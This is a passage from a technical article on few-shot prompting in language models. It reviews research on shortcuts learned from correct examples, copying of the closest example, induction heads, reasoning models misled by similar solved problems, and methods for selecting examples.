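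The models then did better on questions whose length matched the examples with the same label, and worse on the rest. The effect generally began at about eight examples and grew with more, up to the 32 that Schoch and Ji tried. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words was enough to cause it. Tang and colleagues found the opposite trend for a planted sentence, which did less damage as the number of examples rose. This may be because a sentence repeated word for word is easy to notice in a single example, while a difference in length shows up only over several. In tests of OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, Schoch and Ji saw no consistent relation between model size and the strength of the bias.

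They also used the effect to correct a model. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 200 examples in which one label always went with short inputs, then countered the resulting bias in its weights by prompting it with 16 examples that had the opposite pattern.

Examples can also be too similar in wording. Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, used 5,760 questions built from six sentence templates to test a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. In the first template, a person walks along one shore of a lake and the model must say which direction the lake is in. If the person is on the east shore, the answer is west. Guessing among the eight possible directions gets 12.5%. When the model was given 16 correct examples that all came from the first template, its accuracy on the other five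 fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. Examples drawn from all six templates raised its accuracy on the whole set from 4.38% to 11.43%.

Andreakis and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortcut learned from the first template, where the answer is always the opposite of the shore's direction. This explanation doesn't quite fit the other five templates. The opposite-direction rule works on three of them but fails on the two in which the person walks along the shore of an island and the question is where the sea is, so a model that had learned it would have scored about 60%. When they fine-tuned the same model on the first template alone, it scored 58.73% overall and got nothing right on the two island templates, as the rule predicts. The result for the 16 examples does show that correct examples of one kind can hurt a weak model, but here the model seems to have been failing in some other way. With 400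 examples from the first template, it answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions.

### Correct examples that do harm

In these studies, the examples differ from ordinary ones in some way that isn't apparent from their labels. Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of such a difference when every example is certainly correct. They edited the inputs of examples and gave each edited input its correct label. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is favourable, but changing "can" to "can't" makes it unfavourable, so they changed the label to match.

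Their main test used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, with 32 examples in each prompt. They edited a random selection of the examples, ranging from none to all, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Every example and question came with an instruction to label the sentiment. They did not edit the questions.

A control experiment replaced example sentences with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east", which should disrupt the prompt without pointing towards another rule. The last column of the table gives accuracy when all 32 sentences were neutral.

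| Model | No examples | 0% edited | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
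| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With 32 correct but edited examples, Llama-2-7B scored almost 40 points lower than with no examples, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 32 points lower. Neutral sentences lowered both scores far less, so a general disruption of the prompt explains only part of the loss. Most of the models scored close to 100% without examples, so examples could hardly improve their scores on this test.

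Qiu and colleagues suggest that edits such as "can't" make reversal stand out, and that the model then applies it to sentences that contain no negation. Edited examples with a negation fit both "label what the sentence means" and "label the opposite of the sentiment word", while an unedited example fits only the first rule. The table is consistent with this explanation, since accuracy fell sharply only when no unedited examples were left. Llama-3.1-8B lost half a point when the first eight of its 32 examples were edited, and about 25 points when the last eight were.

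The harm also depends on the questions. Qiu and colleagues ran the same prompts on questions edited in the same way as the examples, and here the edited examples generally gave better results than the ordinary ones. Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% on the edited questions with no examples, 48.0% with 32 ordinary examples and 88.7% with 32 edited ones. Qwen2.5-32B scored 100% on the ordinary questions with ordinary examples, but those same examples lowered its score on the edited questions from 79.1% to 37.3%. Two of the smallest models, Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, did worse on the edited questions with edited examples than with ordinary ones.

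### The utility of an example

Because one example can help with some questions and hurt with others, Qiu and colleagues define its utility relative to a set of questions. Let E(D) be the model's error rate on those questions with the examples D in the prompt. Then

utility of example i = E(D without example i) − E(D)

A positive utility means the example reduces errors. If the error rate is 9% with all the examples and 8% without the fifth, the fifth example has a utility of −1 point, however correct it is. Measuring this for a prompt of 32 examples takes 33 runs over questions with known answers, one with the full prompt and one with each example left out. The results hold only for that prompt, because an example's utility also depends on the other examples. Two near-identical examples can each have a utility of about zero, because removing one leaves the other in place, even though removing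 both would raise the error rate.

Qiu and colleagues connect the formula to the effect of edited examples by giving each example a weight w for its influence on the answer, with the weights summing to 1. Let m be the total weight of the edited examples. Removing one of them lowers m to (m − w) ÷ (1 − w). With 32 equally weighted examples, half of them edited, m falls from 16/32 = 0.500 to 15/31 = 0.484. If errors on ordinary questions increase with m, removing the example reduces errors, so its utility is negative. This mostly restates the finding, because it assumes that errors increase with m, but it also shows that m can differ from the share of examples that are edited. If a model gives more weight to the examples nearest the question, an edited example there adds more to m than one farther away.

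The position tests fit this idea for one model but not another. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the edited examples were placed randomly and 58.1% when they came last, next to the question. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the edited examples at the start of the prompt (85.2%) than at the end (92.8%). Edited examples that looked less like the originals did less harm when they made up a small share of the prompt.

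### Logic and arithmetic

Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the problem statements of example logic puzzles from ProverQA and shuffled the premises, leaving the reasoning chains and answers unchanged. Each prompt had eight examples, and the results are averages over five runs. The edits had little effect on the easy puzzles. On the hard ones, editing all eight examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9%, about a point below its score with no examples. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its 56.5% without examples. The larger recent models changed little, with Gemma-4-31B going from 85.9% to 84.6% and Qwen3.5-27B from 87.1% to 86.6%. Gemma-4-31B did slightly better with no examples, at 87.3%.

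For arithmetic word problems, they added irrelevant numbers to the examples. In a question about how many marbles there are, for instance, "4 marbles" became 4 marbles weighing 50 kg. They tested only the three Llama 2 models, with 16 examples and ten runs. On the complex problems, editing every example cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the other two held steady. On the simple problems, the 7-billion and 70-billion models lost 9.4 and 6.4 points, and the 13-billion model lost nothing. It is harder to say what shortcut the examples could have taught here. The edited examples show a solver ignoring irrelevant numbers, which ought to be useful, and the test questions contained no irrelevant numbers to misuse. A weak model may have trouble using cluttered examples.

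### Resistance in newer models

The results for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, and GPT-4's good score on Hindsight Neglect, support the view that newer and larger models largely avoid these failures. The two open models also did better on edited film-review questions with ordinary examples than with none, a test Qwen2.5-32B had failed badly. But smaller models from the same recent families are still vulnerable. When every example was edited, Gemma-4-2B lost about 17 points on film reviews and Qwen3.5-9B lost 8.

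A model that resists shortcuts on a familiar task may not resist them on an unfamiliar one. If it labels film reviews perfectly without examples, it already gives nearly all its weight to the intended rule, and 32 odd examples are unlikely to shift it. It has no such prior for a company's private meaning of "urgent". Qiu and colleagues tested only open models on public datasets, with Qwen3.5's reasoning mode switched off, so their results don't show how a reasoning model would treat the examples. The easiest precaution for a prompt writer is still to add a correct example that separates the intended rule from the likely shortcut. Pairs that differ by a minimal edit separate the two most sharply, but they can mislead a model that copies from whichever example is more similar to the input.

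### Training models to resist shortcuts

Another approach is to train a model on prompts in which the shortcut fails. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues did this with a small network that labels pictures, not with a language model (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2024). One of their datasets shows land birds and water birds, usually against a matching background, so a water background is a shortcut for "water bird". The network read up to 512 labelled pictures before labelling a new one.

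Ordinary training failed in two ways. The network memorised the task and ignored the examples, so on the hardest group of pictures it did no better with 512 examples than with two. It also relied on the background. To prevent memorising, Harutyunyan and colleagues scrambled the numbers that represent the pictures, in a different way for each training sequence, so the network had to work out the task from the examples. To break the shortcut, they let the background match the label in the examples but made it uninformative in the pictures the network had to label. A network that followed the background then made errors, which training corrected.

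The result matched and sometimes beat standard methods for avoiding such cues, but it did not carry over to new tasks with their own misleading cues. Training on a wide variety of artificial tasks fixed this for new tasks built in a similar way. On other kinds of task, performance depended on the strength of the misleading cue.

Researchers have tried consistency training, which teaches a language model to give the same answer with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of it on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They trained the models only on suggested answers, then tested them on five other kinds of cue, including few-shot examples with wrong labels and examples with a spurious pattern of squares.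 All four versions made the models follow the trained cue less. The benefit was weaker on average for the five untrained kinds, and one version hardly changed how often the Llama model followed them.

The training also reduced the influence of hints that named the correct answer about as much as it reduced the influence of hints that named a wrong one, even on the same questions. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy the goal of consistency training by ignoring the cue, so the training does not reward it for telling a good hint from a bad one. Their tests of correct hints did not include few-shot examples, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would also learn less from good examples.

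## How models copy the example closest to the question

Suppose the company's prompt includes the colour-menu message with its correct label, ROUTINE, and a customer then writes "The app won't open the login page since this morning". A customer who can't log in can't use the service, so the label should be URGENT. But the new message differs from the colour-menu message by only two words, and a model may answer ROUTINE for that reason alone. An example included to keep the model from relying on the words "won't open" would then have led to a wrong answer.

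### Induction heads

This kind of copying starts with attention heads. A head computes a vector (a list of numbers) at the current position and compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier position. Each comparison gives a score s, and the head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position j = e^(sj) ÷ (sum of e^(si) over all positions i)

The head's output is a weighted sum of a second vector from each position, called the value. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the position's score, so one good match can outweigh many poor ones. If the answer attached to the closest example scores 3 and the answers of eight other examples each score 0 (invented numbers), the closest one gets 20.1 ÷ 28.1, or about 72% of the weight.

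Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that use this mechanism to continue repeated text. When "Mr Dursley" has appeared once and "Mr" comes up again, such a head makes "Dursley" more probable. This takes two heads in different layers. The first records at each position which fragment came just before it, so the position of "Dursley" holds the information that "Mr" preceded it. The second, the induction head, matches the current fragment to that record and raises the probability of "Dursley". The rule, [A][B] ... [A] → [B], works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues use repeated random sequences, which a model can't have memorised in training, to identify induction heads. A head qualifies if it attends to the fragment that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and makes that fragment more probable.

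Literal matching is of limited use in a few-shot prompt because the same arrow comes just before the answer in every example. To favour one label over another, an attention head has to match the inputs too, and different inputs are rarely identical. Olsson and colleagues found heads that match more loosely, completing [A*][B*] ... [A] → [B] when A* only resembles A. In one test on a model with 13 billion weights, each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories, as in "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". One head placed about 65% of its attention on lines with the same combination as the current line, and it often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but had a different combination.

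"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares induction heads to a nearest-neighbour method, which answers a new case by looking up the most similar old one. The paper proposes that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but it describes its evidence for this as correlational and has causal evidence only for small models.

### Matching by class

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the steps of few-shot labelling in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Their prompts listed up to twelve short sentences with labels. The labels were often invented, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones.

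About twenty heads in the middle layers first carry the class of each sentence, such as "pleasant", to the position of its label. That position then holds a key (the class) and a value (the label). When the model reaches the question, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the question's class with the stored keys and copy the labels that match. Another two dozen heads counteract the model's tendency to favour the most recent label.

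Gao and Gao tested these steps by moving internal values between prompts that differed in a single place. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing one of six example sentences with a sentence of the other class, while keeping the original label, lowered the margin by 2.87. Replacing an example sentence with another of the same class changed it by only 0.08.

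So in these prompts the model copied from examples of the right class, and it hardly mattered which sentence an example contained. This fits the label-copying heads that Halawi and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain why one very similar example should count for more than the rest. For that to happen, the keys would have to carry details of the sentence as well as its class, or other heads would have to match the wording directly.

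Models may copy in two ways. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy single text fragments from others that copy whole words or concepts. When the researchers switched off the first kind, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

Copying is only part of what a model does with examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose combined output acts as a compact description of the task. Adding that output while the model processes a prompt without examples can make it perform the task. In 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above 1 billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as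 removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads were kept.

Yin and Steinhardt's finding seems to conflict with Gao and Gao's account, in which few-shot learning relies heavily on copying heads. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A model can learn what an arbitrary label such as "foo" means only by retrieving it from the prompt, but for a familiar task it mostly needs to recognise which task it is. Yin and Steinhardt also chose their induction heads by how well they copied random sequences, and a head that matches by class may score poorly on that test.

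### The copying effect

Lyu and colleagues showed in 2022 that a close example can strongly influence an answer. They gave GPT-J prompts built from three sets of reviews, choosing the examples either at random or by their similarity to the question. Compared with correct labels, random labels reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were chosen at random, as Min and colleagues had found, but significantly when the examples were the nearest ones.

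In one case, the question is a review of a player that may be cool but isn't worth its price, and one example calls a player "not worth any price". The model answered "great" when that example was labeled "great" and "terrible" when it was labeled "terrible".

They then put the question itself among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label, and counted how often the model repeated that label.

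| Model | Identical example has the right label | Identical example has the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 94.2% | 81.7% |

The right-hand column is better evidence of copying, because a model that repeats a right label may have worked out the answer. GPT-J repeated the wrong label 73.9% of the time. With 16 ordinary, correctly labelled examples, it scored 84.4% on the same dataset, so it would have agreed with the wrong label about 16% of the time if it had ignored the example identical to the question.

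Lyu and colleagues needed to suppress this effect because their method, Z-ICL, uses no labelled data. It takes sentences similar to the question from a large collection of text, gives them random labels and uses them as examples. These examples show the model the kind of input and the possible answers, but if the model copies the label of the closest sentence, its answer is random.

Their first remedy is to replace each similar sentence with the one next to it in the collection, which usually has the same subject and style but doesn't resemble the question as closely. The second is to label the examples with synonyms of the permitted answers, such as "good" and "bad" when the model has to choose between "great" and "terrible". These labels still show that the task is about opinion, but copying one word for word no longer produces a permitted answer.

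GPT-J averaged 61.0% over six datasets with no examples and 58.5% when the prompt contained the most similar sentences with random labels. The two remedies together raised the average to 65.8%, close to the 67.9% it reached with 16 correctly labelled examples. These averages come from a scoring method that compares how probable the input is given each label. When GPT-J predicted the label directly, the remedies still helped on average, but on a set of tweets it scored 20.5% with them, compared with 39.5% with no examples.

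Both remedies suit prompts whose labels carry no information, because copying those labels can only do harm. When the labels are right, copying often helps because similar questions tend to have the same answer, which is one reason to retrieve similar examples. Synonyms also work only if the model already knows what the labels mean, so they wouldn't work for "Foo" or a company's private categories.

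### A test that separates copying from applying the rule

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task in which copying the nearest example and applying the rule give different answers. Each prompt describes a tiny invented language that marks two attributes of a word with endings. In one prompt, "small" adds -ek, "big" adds -an, "one" adds -lu and "many" adds -dor. The prompt shows each ending on its own, then three of the four combinations, and asks for the fourth on a new word:

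| Attributes | New word | Form |
|---|---|---|
| small, one | kraix | kraix-ek-lu |
| big, one | lask | lask-an-lu |
| big, many | doot | doot-an-dor |
| small, many | glev | ? |

The rule gives glev-ek-dor. A model that judges closeness by the first attribute would pick "small, one" as the closest example, and copying its endings gives glev-ek-lu. Every prompt uses new words and endings, so a model can't recall the answer from training.

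Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the copied form, pc, and the form that follows the rule, pr:

P(copy) = pc ÷ (pc + pr)

If the model gives the copied form a probability of 0.06 and the correct form 0.02, P(copy) is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. The study tested 17 open models and counted a P(copy) of at least 0.70 as copying and one of at most 0.30 as composing, which means combining the endings as the rule requires.

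| Family | P(copy), by number of weights |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M: 0.91; 1.4B: 0.75; 2.8B: 0.73; 6.9B: 0.83; 12B: 0.80 |
| OLMo-2 | 1B: 0.58; 7B: 0.21; 13B: 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.86; 1.5B: 0.49; 3B: 0.10; 7B: 0.02 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.50; 1.7B: 0.09; 4B: 0.01; 8B: 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.09 |

Six models copied, eight composed and three fell in between. Yang and colleagues conclude that size does not explain the grouping, since Pythia with 12 billion weights copies and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion composes. This holds across families, but within OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, each model copied less than the next smaller one. Pythia was the only family where size made no clear difference. Greater size seems to reduce copying only when training has given a model some ability to compose.

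P(copy) also compares only two possible answers. OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights has a P(copy) of 0.21, but when it had to write the answer without a list of choices, it got the full form right on only 30% of prompts. It mostly wrote the word with a single ending.

Yang and colleagues tested which part of the prompt controls the answer by blocking attention from the final position to chosen words, without deleting them. They tracked m, the logarithm of pr ÷ pc, which is positive when the correct form is more probable than the copied one. In Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, m was −2.1, so the copied form was about eight times as probable as the correct one. Blocking the conflicting ending in the closest example (-lu in the table above) raised m to +2.6. In Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, m started at +8.9, and blocking the requested value, here the word "many", lowered it to −1.5. Blocking unrelated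 lines had little effect in either kind of model. The copying models therefore depended more on the closest example, and the composing models more on what the question asked for.

The copying models still processed the question. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the requested value with one from a prompt that asked for the other value. Pythia models then switched to the matching combination if the prompt had already shown it, but rarely did so if they had to construct it.

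### How the preference changes in training

Yang and colleagues ran the same test on copies of some open models saved at intervals during training. OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights learned the parts of the task first. After about 76 billion tokens of training text, it usually got the first ending right on its own, and after about 340 billion it usually got the second ending right. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested value overtook the closest example as the main influence on the answer.

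At that point, the model was still no better than chance at picking the correct form out of four. It beat chance only at about 1.5 trillion fragments, and could regularly write the form without a list of choices only after about 3.6 trillion. Measuring accuracy alone would have hidden the earlier change in what the model relied on.

In every training run that ended in composing, the requested value had more influence than the closest example by the time accuracy rose above guessing. Eleven of the sixteen published runs never reached the researchers' standard for accuracy. The order in which the parts appear is less certain. In a version of the task that used short codes instead of made-up words, the same OLMo-2 model could build unseen combinations long before it reliably reproduced the ones shown in the prompt.

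### Reasoning models and solved problems

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may copy more than a label from an example, such as a whole method, an intermediate number or an assumption. A person who studies a solved problem is supposed to transfer these parts to new problems, but models seem to do this poorly.

*GitOfThoughts* (2026) reports a test of this on 200 hard problems from the MATH benchmark. A model with 7 billion weights got 53.0% right without examples. The researchers added one solved problem to the prompt and varied how closely it resembled the question. Near-verbatim repeats of the question raised accuracy to as much as 65%. Problems that used the same method with different numbers showed no sign of helping, changing accuracy by −4.1 points (interval −9.7 to +1.5). A model 4.5 times as large gained about twice as much from the near-repeats and still nothing from the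 shared method.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Harm to Help* that adding similar solved problems to the prompt made reasoning models less accurate. For each question, they took the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They tested three Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the larger with 32 billion weights. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

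The harm grew with the number of examples, and it affected the 32-billion-parameter model too. The examples were neither weak nor out of date, flaws that could plausibly explain earlier reports that reasoning models do worse with few-shot prompts. But the solutions retrieved for AIME questions averaged more than 6,000 tokens each, so three of them could fill much of the 32,000 tokens the models could handle. Wang and colleagues compared these prompts with prompts that had no examples, so their comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from that of length.

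Wang and colleagues' evidence for copying comes from reading the models' reasoning. In one case, the example problem is to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to around 18. The question uses the same digits but is about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model's reasoning reused the split, requiring the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions to each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues present this as a mistake caused by the shared phrase "digits 1–8".

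The conclusion is in fact true. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even. It can't be more than 26 − 10 = 16, and it must be a multiple of 11 for the number to be divisible by 11. Only zero meets all three conditions, so each sum is 18. According to Wang and colleagues, the model skipped this argument and the requirement that the last digit be even. The case is good evidence that models copy steps, but a weak example of a copied step being false.

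The second cause they identify is a failure to transfer a strategy. In one case, the example's solution turned a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs. The question was about choosing chairs in a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has a chosen chair on both sides, which forbids three chosen chairs in a row. The useful part of the example was its method of listing what the rule forbids, but the model skipped that step and required that no two chosen chairs be adjacent, a much stricter rule. The model may also have been copying, since the example was about forbidden pairs.

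A physics case shows a failure of transfer more clearly. The example calculates how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. It finds the particle's lifetime at rest, converts it to the longer lifetime measured in the laboratory, and multiplies that by the speed. On a question that needed the same three steps, the model left out the conversion, so its distance was too short.

### Insight-to-Solve

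Wang and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by removing the example before the model answered. The model reasoned with the example in the prompt, then answered from a second prompt containing only the question and that reasoning. This worked better than the ordinary one-example prompt but worse than a prompt with no examples, presumably because the example had already affected the reasoning.

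Their fuller method, Insight-to-Solve, also hides the example's solution while the model solves the new question. First, the model lists the similarities and differences between the example's question and the new one, without solving either. It then reads the example's solution together with this list and extracts only the techniques that should carry over. Finally, it uses those notes to solve the new question. In an extended version, the model then suggests corrections to its reasoning, checks them and applies the best one, for up to three rounds.

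The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, in per cent, averaged over five runs. In the last two columns, the model sees no examples and answers each question 3 or 32 times, and its most frequent answer is used.

| Model | No examples | Insight-to-Solve | With corrections | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
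| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.7 |

GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, rose from 34.0% to 48.0%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. Gains on GPQA were smaller, up to about 4 points for the three models in the table.

The method turns a harmful example into a harmless one, and the result beats a prompt without examples. It is harder to tell how much the example contributes. Without any example, a model with 14 billion weights that criticised and revised its own answer scored 56.7%, which is more than basic Insight-to-Solve scored. A vote among 32 answers did slightly better than the extended version in all three rows. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3 points is about one problem.

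### Changing the model to copy less

Prompt writers can't always avoid close examples, so some researchers have tried to reduce copying in the model itself. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, looked for the individual units, or neurons, responsible for it. They used the task of counting the vowels in a name, with examples such as New York → 2 and Lyon → 1. They call a wrong answer a copying error if it matches one of the examples' answers. For Florida, the right answer is 3, so 2 or 1 would be a copying error.

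They collected prompts on which a model made such errors. They raised each neuron's value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and measured how much the neuron shifted probability between the correct answer and the answers in the prompt. They then permanently set the most influential neurons to zero, using accuracy on other vowel-counting prompts to choose the layer and the share of neurons to remove (between 1% and 10%). They later tested the changed model on tasks they had not used to make these changes.

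Ali and colleagues removed selected neurons from language models and tested the models on capitalizing letters. With one example in the prompt, accuracy rose from 24% to 51% in a model with 350 million weights and from 24% to 53% in the smallest GPT-2. Removing the same number of random neurons gave 23% and 34%, respectively. With four examples, the first model improved only from 92% to 97%, and GPT-2 was already at 100%. They also report gains for Llama 2 and Llama 3 on film-review sentences and on counting objects.

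This definition of a copying error suits tasks with many possible answers. When there are only two labels and the prompt shows both, every wrong answer counts as a copying error, so the film-review results provide little evidence about copying. The definition also doesn't account for which example the answer came from.

Yang and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tried to suppress copying. As they continued training a model with 360 million weights, they penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer, until those heads almost stopped attending to the closest example's ending. The model still never wrote the correct form. Removing interference can reveal an ability like capitalising a letter, which appears many times in even a small model's training data, but it can't help a model that has never learned to combine new endings.

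The researchers reduced copying by giving the model practice. During further training of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, they replaced 3% of the text with invented documents that define endings and then ask for them. The probability of copying, P(copy), fell from 0.82 to almost zero within 50 million fragments of text, and the model eventually wrote the correct form nearly every time. The skill didn't extend far beyond what the model had practised, and five larger models trained on such documents showed no overall gain on two other tests of combining rules.

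Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) report in *Contrast Matters* that the similarity of the examples to the question also matters during training. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on prompts that each contained up to five examples and a question with its right answer. The main task was translation from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. The training examples were random in one version, the ones most similar to the question in another, and a mix of both in a third.

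Models trained on random examples gained almost nothing when a later prompt contained an example very similar to the question. They did worse in that case than models fine-tuned without any examples, because they had learned to ignore the examples in the prompt. Models trained only on similar examples used close examples well but were weaker when the prompt had none. Other models were trained on a mix, in which some prompts contained one similar example among random ones, so that the model had to work out which example was relevant. These models did well, or nearly as well as the best, at every level of similarity.

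Malu and colleagues also tested for blind copying. They put a paraphrase of the question among the examples and shuffled the answers so that every example had the wrong one. A model that goes by similarity should repeat the answer next to the paraphrase, while one that copies regardless of similarity may repeat any of the others. Models trained only on similar examples scored highest for copying the other answers, but the increase was mild. The measure is also flawed because those answers still include the correct translation. A model that ignored the examples and translated well would score highly too. The experiments did not include labelling or long reasoning, so it is unclear whether mixed training would protect against the copied steps that Wang and colleagues saw.

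## How correct examples are selected

A company with 100 labelled messages can build about 7.5 quadrillion prompts with eight examples, counting each ordering separately (100 × 99 × ... × 93). Nobody can test them all, so researchers have developed rules for choosing examples. Some rules pick new examples for every question, and others pick one set for a whole task. A common rule is to prefer examples that resemble the question, which are also the ones a model is most likely to copy.

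### Nearest neighbours

The procedure needs a pool of labelled examples and an encoder, a small network that turns a text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. An example's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector e and the question's vector q:

cos(q, e) = (q1 × e1 + q2 × e2 + ...) ÷ (|q| × |e|)

The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The k examples with the highest scores go into the prompt.

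In this example, the question "The app won't open the login page since this morning" has the vector (4, 3). The example's vectors are invented, and each has two numbers and a length of 5. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers.

| Candidate | Label | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The app won't open the colour menu since this morning" | ROUTINE | (3, 4) | 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 |
| "I can't log in on any of my devices" | URGENT | (5, 0) | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 |
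| "How do I change my profile picture?" | ROUTINE | (0, 5) | 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60 |

The method picks the colour-menu message first, although its label is wrong for this question. It adds the login message, whose label is right, only when there is room for a second example.

Jiachang Liu and colleagues used nearest neighbours with GPT-3 in 2022, and later studies use the method as a standard baseline. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six datasets with eight examples per question. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46.4% with random examples to 66.3%. On the other five datasets, the gain was between 0.9 and 8.7 points.

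The gain can be far larger when there are many labels. *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) sorts customer requests by intent, including banking requests with 77 possible intents. Its selector uses shared words and relative length to predict whether a candidate example has the same label as the new request. Almost all the learned weight fell on shared words, and ranking by shared words alone scored 91.9% with Qwen3 8B, against 92.3% for the full selector.

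Wang and Jia use an idealised model to explain why selecting similar examples helps. The model answers correctly whenever at least one example has the right label. If each of k examples independently has the right label with probability p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Five random examples from 77 equally common intents include the right label about 6% of the time. If each similar example has the right label half the time (an invented figure), five of them include it 97% of the time. Llama 2 7B behaved roughly like this model, with 2.1% accuracy on random examples and 81.1% on selected ones. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger OpenAI model, usually answered correctly without a matching example. It scored 83.9% with random examples and 92.3% with selected ones.

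On a dataset with 150 intents, the same selector lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy to 84.6%, from 91.6% with random examples. Wang and Jia attribute the drop to requests such as "set a reminder" and "set a timer", which look alike but need different labels.

Choosing examples by similarity can also mislead when a problem's wording has little to do with the method needed to solve it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, tested DeepSeek 7B on six tasks, and nearest neighbours scored below random examples on three. On modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), nearest neighbours scored 52.2% and random examples 66.9%. Their nearest-neighbour method may be weaker than the usual one, because in one artificial test they describe it as choosing examples close to a whole set of training questions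 rather than to the question being answered.

### Trained retrievers

An example that resembles the question may not help the model answer it, so in 2022 Ohad Rubin and colleagues trained a retriever, EPR, on a more direct measure of usefulness. For each training question x with a known answer y, they scored a candidate example e by P(y | e, x), the probability a language model gives the right answer after reading e and then x. Suppose the probability of URGENT for the login question is 0.9 after the message about devices and 0.3 after the colour-menu message (invented numbers). Training then moves the question's vector towards the first message's vector and away from the second's. For a new question, the retriever finds the examples with the nearest trained vectors, without running the language model to score them.

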